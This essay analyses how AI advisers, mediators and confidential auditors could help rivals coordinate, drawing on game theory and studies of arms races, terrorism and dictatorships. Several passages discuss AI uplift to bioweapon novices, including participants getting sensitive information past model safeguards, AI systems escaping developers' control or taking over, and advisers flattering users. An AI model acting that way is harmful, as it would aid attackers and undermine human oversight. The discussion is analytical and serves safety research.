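If governments stopped overestimating what AGI could do for their armies, some of them might slow down. Others would still gain by developing it first, so better information alone would not stop them from racing.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, distinguishes epistemic tools from coordination tools. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasting and fact-checking, help people foresee dangers and plan for them. Coordination tools help people reach agreements and keep them. One epistemic tool in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) would work like a search engine for questions about the future, giving odds as good as a top human forecaster's.

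Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several coordination tools. In automated negotiation, each side tells an AI delegate what it wants, and a neutral system looks for a deal both delegates would accept. In confidential verification, an AI auditor reads one side's secret files, answers questions both sides have agreed on, and keeps no copy.

How much each tool could help depends on the conflict. In the table, advice means accurate forecasts and analysis that each side gets separately. Mediation adds a go-between who talks to both sides. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing, and enforceable commitment means that a side loses more than it gains by breaking a deal.

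| Situation | Advice alone | Mediation | Verification | Enforceable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | Enough, if people believe it | Helps people compare evidence | Rarely needed | Not needed |
| Stag hunt | Helps, but each side must also trust the other | Often enough | Reassures a distrustful side | Works, but is more than they need |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Helps only if it changes the payoffs | Finds a deal that neither side will keep | Catches cheats, but doesn't deter them alone | Solves it |
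| Hidden information | Limited, since the rival has the facts | Limited, since each side has reason to mislead | Solves it if the secrets stay safe | Lets a side stake something on its claims |
| Commitment problem | May only confirm the fear | Finds a deal that won't last | Helps if it can limit the shift in power | Solves it if it survives the shift in power |
| Pure opposition | Helps each side fight | None | None | Works only if outsiders impose it |

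### Shared mistakes and the unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories want to prevent epidemics, but all wrongly believe that a modified virus is harmless. One convincing study could stop all ten from releasing it. But if only nine know that the virus is dangerous, the tenth can still cause an epidemic by itself.

When many people can each take an action alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. For example, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, but it took only one person to cause the damage. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

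If ten well-meaning actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.9^10, or 35%. So the chance that at least one acts is 65%. Pooling their judgments reduces the danger very quickly:

| Who has to approve | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% |
| At least two | 26% |
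| At least three | 7% |
| A majority (six or more) | 0.015% |

Requiring all ten to approve would prevent even more harmful acts, but it would block too many good ones. If each actor had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good act, at least one would veto it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse.

The figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same AI model, and it is wrong 10% of the time, they will all be wrong at once and a vote will change nothing. The chance of disaster is then 10%, which is much lower than if ten independent actors each did as they liked, but hundreds of times higher than if they thought separately and then voted.

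Pooling has worked in practice. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

People who can't consult each other can still be more cautious. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, projects are equally likely to be good or bad, and people's errors in judging them are typically as large as the real differences between projects. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever they estimate the project's value to be above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people, at least 1. An AI adviser could make this correction for its principal by asking whether the plan would still look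 good if everyone else who could carry it out had decided against it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking that a bias towards acting alone was useful. In any case, the benefits of leaks and unpopular inventions are a poor guide to acts that could kill millions of people and can't be undone.

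The unilateralist's curse affects people who all want what is best for everyone, and they can reduce it by voting on whether to act. A government that wants an advantage over its neighbours has no reason to accept the result of such a vote.

### Trust and temptation

In a stag hunt, advice to one side may not be enough, because that side also has to believe that its rival will hold back. Suppose A will hold back if it is more than 50% sure that B will, but is only 40% sure. An inspector visits B. Such inspectors clear 90% of rivals that are holding back and 10% of those preparing to attack. If the inspector clears B, A's confidence rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%, so even an imperfect inspector can be good enough to keep the peace.

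The same report would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, A gets 3 points if both sides hold back and 4 if it attacks while B holds back, so A would attack even if it were certain that B was holding back. Verification helps only if cheating is punished. Attacking always gains A 1 point, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 point is enough to deter it. If inspectors catch only half of all attacks, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

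*CoopEval* (2026) tests AI agents with four ways of sustaining cooperation: repetition, reputation, contracts and mediation. Repetition lets players punish an attack in later rounds. Suppose each side will attack forever once the other has attacked. Attacking first then earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Players also mustn't know which round is the last, since they would all attack in it. Repetition may not help in a race to build the first superintelligence, because only one round may matter.

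A contract can make a player share what it gains from the other player's cooperation. In *CoopEval*, the agents propose the terms themselves and vote on which proposal to adopt.

They choose mediators in the same way. A mediator here can act for the players as well as talk to them. Suppose each side can hand its decision to a mediator that holds back if both sides use it, but attacks on behalf of the side that uses it if only one does. If B uses the mediator, A gets 3 by using it too and at most 2 by deciding for itself. If B doesn't, A loses nothing by using the mediator, which would attack on its behalf. Both sides can therefore safely use the mediator, and neither attacks.

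But the sides have to give up control, and an instruction-following AI is badly suited to this. If A owns the mediator, A can wait for B to disarm and then order an attack. An AI that enforces a treaty would have to follow it even when its owner objects, which conflicts with the obedience that makes such systems attractive to developers. One solution would be to have the AI take instructions from a joint treaty body. The rivals would then have to trust that nobody could hack the system, and Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today.

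### Does it help to know where the danger begins?

Information can sometimes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which is much easier to solve. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. They did not tell the students that the game was about climate change.

Each student could buy up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost a large sum, usually €15. The students could announce targets and pledges before buying, but didn't have to keep to them.

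Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of them reached it. The other 20 knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and none of them avoided the catastrophe. Sixteen of these groups bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. The groups that knew only the range had proposed higher targets than the groups with a known threshold, but bought only about half as many chips.

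Half of the groups in each condition knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. This made no significant difference. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the exact loss succeeded, compared with eight of the ten that knew both.

The payoffs explain why the threshold mattered so much. Suppose it is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips. A student who buys none saves €5.25 but loses €15 in the catastrophe, so buying 15 is better as long as the others do, which makes this a stag hunt. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. The buyer therefore pays €1 for a benefit of €0.20, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

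By the same reasoning, the game should change when the possible range is about 16 chips wide, since each chip then reduces the risk by enough to pay for itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups in each:

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|
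| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition all had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results for the known threshold and the widest range are the same as in 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

A late warning may be less effective. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds to reach a threshold. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

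Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold from the start raised at least $120, compared with seven of the ten that got the precise warning, four of the ten that got the vague one and three of the ten that never got a warning. Groups with the precise warning gave significantly more in the second half than groups with none, but the difference in how many raised $120 was not statistically significant.

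These results suggest that, for AI, finding out where the danger begins could be more useful than finding out how bad a catastrophe would be. For example, if researchers showed that models above a certain level of ability can escape their developers' control, rivals could agree to stay below that level. But nobody can yet locate such a point precisely, and the danger may increase gradually instead. The experiments also offered no prize for crossing the threshold first, so they probably make cooperation look easier than it would be in an AI race.

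Where the threshold remains uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't take part. If a country would lose more from these restrictions than it saves by staying out, it will want to join as long as others do.

### Secrets and broken promises

Mediation works less well when each side has something to hide. The state in the earlier example risks war by demanding 90% of a territory because it can't tell how much its rival would lose by fighting. The rival would tell a mediator that it would lose little, whether or not this was true. Forethought accepts that no mediator can completely remove the incentive to mislead, but hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile.

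A confidential auditor could do better by checking the rival's files and reporting only whether war would do the rival little damage. Suppose the first state promises to demand only 65% if the auditor confirms this. The rival would then keep 35% instead of the 30% it could expect from war, and the first state would get 65% instead of 50%. In 1904 such an auditor might have let Japan prove its strength to Russia without revealing its plans.

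The rival could still give the auditor forged files. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell real environments from counterfeit ones, and expects that such tools would have to be very reliable to be useful. It recommends starting with easier cases, such as showing that a company obtained its supplies ethically without naming its suppliers.

In a commitment problem, both sides may already know everything relevant. For example, the rising and declining states could avoid war by dividing an income of $100 billion a year, with $45 billion going to the rising state. Once its power has grown, the rising state can demand $64 billion, so it gains $19 billion a year by breaking the deal. It could leave a $100 billion deposit with a neutral country as security, but if it broke the deal and lost the deposit, it would recover the loss in a little over five years. Limiting the rising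 state's weapons from the start, with auditors to check, might work better. The declining state doesn't have to trust the rising state's promise if the rising state never becomes powerful enough to gain by breaking it.

An AI that could enforce treaties could also enforce threats. Suppose each of two states irrevocably orders its AI to attack unless it gets 70% of a territory. They can't both have 70%, so war is certain, even if both leaders would now prefer to back down. Forethought warns of a race to extort others through threats like these, and that people could permanently commit themselves to choices before they are wise enough to make them well.

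Two rivals have nothing to negotiate if every outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. Few conflicts between states are like this, because both sides usually lose something they value by fighting. But if a ruler cares only about destroying a rival, neither a mediator nor an auditor can find a deal. Outsiders would have to disarm the ruler or protect the rival.

### Would everyone act on the same warning?

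The "offramp" argument is that rivals might voluntarily leave an AI race if they all had AI advisers they could trust. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber considers how this could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. For the argument to work, people must turn to AI for advice, the AI must reason reliably enough to deserve their trust, and people must be able to trust the reasoning of one another's advisers. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers would then warn against it, and humanity could act together on the warning.

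The last condition matters because it would let people know that others had received the same advice. Goldhaber imagines a large majority of the world's population discovering that they all oppose a race to superintelligence, which would pressure governments to stop it. Goldhaber opposes building advisers that argue for a halt whatever the evidence, since people would stop trusting them.

Letting each government know that its rival's advisers have given the same warning could work well in a stag hunt, where each side does best to hold back if the other does. In the simple race model, a government facing a 20% risk of doom should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will, and knowing about the shared warning could make it that sure.

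But an adviser can believe that a race is dangerous for everyone and still recommend it to its own principal. If the risk were 5% in the same model, each government would do better by building, whatever the other did. Honest advisers to both governments would have to say so, though they could also recommend a treaty. The argument therefore works without enforcement only if the danger or public pressure is great enough to make each side want to stop when the other does.

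The advisers might also disagree. Goldhaber worries that they will flatter people by confirming their existing beliefs, or that AI companies will train them to play down catastrophic risks. Some groups might then listen to cautious advisers while others raced ahead, which Goldhaber fears would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It would not strictly be a prisoner's dilemma, because the cautious side would still hold back if its rival did. But both sides would end up building, as in the earlier example of two governments that disagree about the risk.

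Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, makes a related proposal in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). If AI systems became good enough at strategy, they might recognise that improving themselves further was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai thinks this is more promising than having the systems refuse to work on better AI, because companies could probably train them out of refusing.

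Dai's main doubt is whether AI will be good enough at this kind of judgment. Developers can improve a model's mathematics by checking its proofs, and its programming by running its code. High-level strategy gives little or no such feedback, so developers must rely on people's opinions of the advice, and people may prefer advice that only sounds wise. Nobody can rerun an intelligence explosion to see whether a warning was correct. A good record of predicting elections would be some evidence that an adviser reasons well, but not much evidence that it understands an event that has never happened.

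Dai is somewhat more hopeful about strategy than about philosophy, because the goal is clearer and AI can build on skills it learns from smaller strategic problems. But improving AI's strategic skill could backfire, since a system that didn't share people's goals would be better able to take over.

One commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* argued that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. If so, AI advisers would help most by designing agreements that rivals could verify, or by presenting evidence so clear that each side could see why the other would accept it.

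### Deals at other people's expense

Sometimes the public benefits when rivals can't cooperate. Suppose two companies each sell a million units a year at $10, and each unit costs $8 to make. Each earns $2 million. If both charged $14 and customers kept buying, each would earn $6 million, and customers would pay $8 million more in total. But each would be tempted to undercut the other, so a secret agreement to charge $14 would be hard to keep. An AI that monitored both companies and fined whichever one cheated would solve their prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense.

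Plotters in a coup often face a stag hunt. Suppose five officers must act together, and each would join if the other four did. If each officer the organiser approaches has a 20% chance of reporting the plot, there is only a 41% chance that none of the four reports it. A confidential service that introduced only officers who had already said they were willing could remove most of this risk.

Forethought acknowledges this problem in its sketch of "background networking", in which AI systems match people according to what they want. Governments and companies can use this information for surveillance if it is widely available, while criminals can use it to find accomplices if it is completely private. Small groups with clear interests already find it easier to organise than large ones. Wealthy groups may also afford the best tools first, since some could need a lot of computing power.

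Forethought still expects the right versions of these tools to do more good than harm, though it considers this an open question. Its optimism rests partly on the rest of society being able to use them to coordinate against cartels and coups. It also thinks someone will build them anyway. It sees less potential for misuse in tools that work openly, such as a system that helps a large group find points of agreement.

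An agreement between AI companies to slow down could use the same tools as a cartel, and might protect the public from unsafe systems or the companies from competition. The companies would have good reason to keep their model designs secret from one another, but they wouldn't need to hide the agreement itself. A regulator could let an auditor inspect their files confidentially, and could require the companies to publish the agreement's terms and the auditor's conclusions.

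## What happens when someone with harmful aims reasons better?

Regulators can inspect companies that want to stay in business, but terrorists and aspiring dictators don't submit to audits. Some of them would also use better AI tools, which could improve both their technical skill and their judgment. A burglar, for example, needs technical skill to pick locks, and judgment to work out which house to rob, when the owners will be away and which accomplice to trust.

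More skill nearly always makes a burglar more dangerous, but better judgment can have the opposite effect. A burglar who thinks carefully may realise that a famous painting is impossible to sell and decide not to steal it.

### How much deliberate harm would cancel the benefit?

Suppose 10,000 people use a powerful AI. Of these, 9,990 mean no harm, but each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster by accident. The other ten want to cause a disaster, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. The expected number of disasters is 0.999 from accidents (9,990 × 0.0001) and 0.1 from attacks (10 × 0.01).

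Giving everyone an AI adviser that halves the chance of an accident would prevent about 0.5 disasters on average. That benefit disappears if the adviser also raises each attacker's chance of success from 1% to about 6%, which would add 0.5 disasters from attacks.

The adviser can help attackers this much because they cause only 9% of the danger at the start. Other assumptions give very different answers:

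| Change to the example | Rise in an attacker's chance of success that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 times |
| The adviser persuades half the attackers to give up | 12 times |
| There are 100 attackers instead of ten | 1.5 times |
| An attack does ten times as much damage as an accident | 1.5 times |

Nobody knows the real numbers, but an attack could easily do more damage than an accident because an attacker can choose the time and place and try again after a failure.

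### The errors of Aum Shinrikyo

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. The cult's biological weapons programme, the most extensive uncovered outside a government, apparently harmed nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) examines the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes through interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project.

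Many of the cult's errors came from poor judgment. The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with useful skills. The cult's hierarchy also gave power and resources to people badly placed to judge the programmes, according to the report's summary, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* adds that the cult released biological material without evidence that it was dangerous, and that members went to Serbia to research earthquake machines.

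One false belief may have delayed the cult for a long time. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know about. It did not revive its biological programme until 1992. With an accurate forecast, the leader, Shoko Asahara, would have known he had little to fear, because the police were remarkably lax.

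A good adviser would also have told Asahara that the biological programme was failing. He eventually noticed this himself, and decided that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons. His explanation was far-fetched, but he was right that the programme was a waste of effort, and the cult went on to kill people with chemical weapons instead. Better advice might have led it to switch sooner. The cult kept going despite accidents and repeated failures, and its leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected.

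Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. But he also says that if the cult had overcome the first obstacle, several others would probably have stopped the biological attacks. If a plan has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the whole plan has a 0.24% chance. Raising one step to 90% increases this only to 0.7%, but raising all five to 90% increases it to 59%. Help with a single technical problem may therefore achieve little, while an adviser that finds each weak point in turn could be far more dangerous.

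Fear of imitators was exaggerated, at least at first. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack happened in that time, but any would-be attackers then didn't have AI to help them.

### Does terrorism achieve what terrorists want?

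A group with political aims has more reason than Aum to stop if violence won't work. Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups had 42 policy objectives between them and achieved three. Those that attacked civilians more often than military targets tended to fail regardless of what they demanded.

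Abrahms's explanation is that people infer a group's aims from what it does. Al-Qaida said it attacked the United States to get the country out of the Persian Gulf and to break its ties with Israel and moderate Muslim governments. But most Americans took the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that al-Qaida wanted to destroy their way of life, according to openDemocracy's *Insurgency vs terrorism*, which draws on Abrahms's study. A government sees little point in conceding to an enemy that it believes has such an aim.

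If Abrahms is right, many attacks on civilians fail the full-information test, because a better-informed group with the same political aims would have done something else. It might have given up violence or attacked soldiers instead. Attacking soldiers would spare civilians but give the group a better chance of winning.

Others think terrorists have a fairly good understanding of what works. The political scientist Robert Pape, quoted by the Middle East Forum, says suicide terrorism is growing "because terrorists have learned that it pays". Abrahms objects that such claims rest on a few famous victories and ignore a much larger number of failures.

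Rose, Murphy and Abrahms debate whether the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004 was a victory for the attackers. It killed about 190 people three days before an election. The government lost, and its successor withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. However, the incoming prime minister had promised before the attack to withdraw them, and many voters were angry that the government had blamed Basque separatists for the bombing.

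Kydd and Walter (2006) point out that a group may gain from violence without winning a concession. It may want to wreck peace talks, outdo a rival group or provoke a government into a brutal response that drives people to join. For a group like this, American retaliation could be part of the plan. Weakness could also explain the pattern Abrahms found, since weak groups may attack civilians because they can't fight an army, and might have failed with any tactic.

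Better judgment is therefore most likely to discourage groups that want a particular concession and are wrong about how to get it. It will not discourage people who want as many deaths as possible, unless argument can change that aim. Abrahms's evidence gives these people no reason to stop, and they are the most likely to attempt a catastrophe.

### Can AI give novices the skill?

Researchers have measured technical uplift much more carefully than uplift in judgment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that represent steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly gave half of them the internet and leading AI models with the usual safety filters turned off, and gave the other half only the internet.

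Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

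So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

Even a modest effect could compound. If an attack required five independent steps and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would become about 5.8 times as likely to succeed, slightly less than the sixfold rise that cancels the benefit in the example of the 10,000 users. But the trial showed no sign of such compounding. In it, AI made completing all three core tasks an estimated 1.3 times as likely, also with a wide range.

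The trial didn't measure whether AI helps people obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. It also didn't test judgment about what to attempt, because the researchers set the goals. People with more training might benefit more from AI, since they can tell when it is wrong.

The AI was wrong quite often. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable approach was 41%, not 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the others, so a new trial might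 well find more uplift.

AI already helps people a great deal with biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so people who were better at judging when to trust an AI would have gained more.

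Later tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that OpenAI has also tested whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that were not yet public. This tests only scientific judgment, so it wouldn't show whether a model could have talked Asahara out of an attack or helped him plan a better one.

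### What rulers don't hear

Rulers can do far more harm than a cult, and they often know little about their own countries. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to exaggerate their harvests to please Mao Zedong. The central government didn't organise systematic relief until about two years into a famine that killed tens of millions. Harrison discusses the theory that even Stalin was a "weak dictator", because he couldn't stop the people he relied on for facts from lying to him.

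*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model of rational rulers. In the model, repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but makes losing power worse. A ruler with more to lose chooses loyal advisers over competent ones, which leads to worse decisions.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into a strength. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI is more likely to distort dictators' decisions. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains the problem as a trade-off for rulers between silencing critics and knowing who is angry, because people who fear punishment hide their anger from the state as well as from their neighbours.

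The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether AI removes this trade-off, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's system for rating how politically sensitive a post is. According to Farrell, training a censorship model on more censored posts hardly improved it, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, doubts that foreign data can fill the gap. People inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear abroad, and they invent new ones when censors learn the old ones. Human censors therefore still decide the ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes the censors will fail, but his account is compatible with Yang's result, since foreign data could help censors a good deal and still leave much undetected.

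Searching a whole population for rare opponents is hard even with a very accurate system. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a system that is 99% accurate in a country where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 other people, so about 99% of those flagged would be innocent. Raising the threshold for suspicion would reduce false alarms but miss more real threats.

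Officials can also corrupt the data. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing relying on those codes would have mistaken a protest for an infection risk.

An AI adviser could avoid some of these problems. It has no family to protect, has learned from text written all over the world, and can estimate a harvest from satellite images without asking a frightened official. But its developers may fear for their own families and train it not to tell the ruler that a war is going badly. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for identifying people the state already suspects, so it could help a ruler catch known opponents without improving the ruler's judgment about whether to start a war.

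Hoping that dictators stay ignorant would be a mistake. Better harvest figures could have saved millions of lives in China if Mao had acted on them. In Iran, street cameras did not prevent huge protests in January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. A ruler who had seen the anger building might have made concessions earlier or arrested the organisers.

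### Who gets the better understanding?

Some people may gain power by understanding events better than everyone else. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* raises the possibility that elites will keep an accurate picture of the world for themselves while deliberately leaving everyone else with a distorted one. They might instead come to believe their own distortions. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely, or which would be worse.

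Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that companies and governments with the best AI will analyse events more deeply and make better strategic moves than their rivals. She also expects AI to weaken an old limit on power. Today, anyone who wants to launch a coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or warn the authorities. A leader with enough obedient AIs could do without those people.

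But Hadshar argues in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) that better understanding can still hinder power grabs. If voters understand their own interests, a leader will struggle to win a majority for dismantling democracy. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they are more likely to resist if people can see what the leader is doing.

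Hadshar doesn't think everyone has to use the tools. Journalists could investigate more with AI that searches public records, and lawyers and economists could use it to expose misleading claims. A few important decision-makers might also behave differently if an AI prompted them to reflect before acting. People can build such tools without a new law, so the tools are useful even if governments and AI companies refuse to act.

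Hadshar wrote the argument in half an hour and deliberately presented only the favourable side. It works best against a leader who still needs public support. A leader who controls the army, or has an army of machines, may be able to ignore the public, though people who saw this coming could try to prevent it. A leader could also make a deal with powerful companies that harms the public. And if the leader's plan really would benefit a majority by harming a minority, people in the majority who understood their own interests would have a reason to support it.

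Hadshar also acknowledges that forecasting and planning tools could help the wrong people if only influential elites use them. A president who planned to ignore an election result would benefit from a private forecast of which judges and generals would resist. If the same forecast were public, the judges and generals would have time to prepare and would know that others were likely to resist too.

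## Does better reasoning change what people want?

Forecasting and planning tools mostly help people get what they already want. For example, a president who wants to stage a coup can learn from a good forecast which generals would resist, and still want to stage it. If better reasoning also changed what people want, it might prevent some of the harm that comes from conflicting interests.

### Goals that depend on beliefs

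A person wants an ultimate goal for its own sake, and an intermediate goal only because it seems likely to bring them something else. Suppose two governments are competing to buy the world's supply of a drug during an epidemic. Each wants to beat the other only because it believes the drug will save its citizens. If a trial shows that the drug doesn't work, both lose interest and stop competing, though neither has become less selfish. If the trial shows that the drug does work, and there is enough for only one country, they will compete harder.

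The race to build AI may depend partly on intermediate goals like this. A government might want to build superintelligence first only because it hopes this will protect it from its rivals' nuclear weapons. If it accepted Fearon's argument that AGI won't provide this protection, it would have much less reason to hurry.

But leaders usually want several things at once. Suppose a leader values being first at 10, 8 for the security it seems to bring and 2 for the glory, and puts the drawbacks of racing at 5. If the leader learns that being first brings no security, they will stop racing, because the drawbacks outweigh the glory. A leader who valued the glory at 6 would keep racing.

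Intermediate goals can also turn into ultimate ones. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people first want money for what it buys and often come to want it for itself. An executive who has spent ten years trying to beat a competitor may likewise come to value winning for itself, and evidence that winning achieves nothing else would then do little to change what the executive wants.

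### Can reasoning supply new goals?

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason by itself can't give anyone a goal. We use it to find out what is true and what our actions will cause, but someone who wanted nothing would have no use for that knowledge. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". He accepted that correcting a belief can remove a desire. For example, someone who wants a piece of fruit may stop wanting it when they learn that it tastes bad, though they still want food that tastes good.

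Bernard Williams developed a similar view in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink what is in a bottle that, unknown to him, contains petrol. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains that Immanuel Kant held the opposite view, that knowing an act is right is enough to give you a reason to do it.

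Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and personal projects as motivations, along with ordinary desires. He also thought deliberation could include imagination, so that vividly picturing an outcome might create a new desire or remove an old one. An adviser may therefore have more motives to appeal to than it first seems. A dictator who feels nothing for his victims may still love his daughter, or want historians to admire him. But if nothing he cares about is connected to his victims' suffering, no sound argument from his motives will lead him to mercy.

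Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any ultimate goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and want only to make paperclips. The thesis doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely. It is a good reason not to assume that a very capable AI will be kind. But it covers all possible minds and is not a theory of human psychology. Humans typically have sympathy, shame and a wish for approval, which others can appeal to when arguing with them, so the thesis gives little reason to think that a general can't be talked out of a coup.

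Derek Parfit's main objection to Hume and Williams is that some goals seem irrational even when they involve no false belief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will feel as bad as on any other day. Most people would say he has a reason to choose the headache, whatever he now wants. A defender of Williams can reply that the man would probably change his mind if he imagined Tuesday properly. But the more new desires imagination can produce, the less Williams's view differs in practice from Parfit's.

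### Would ideal reasoners agree?

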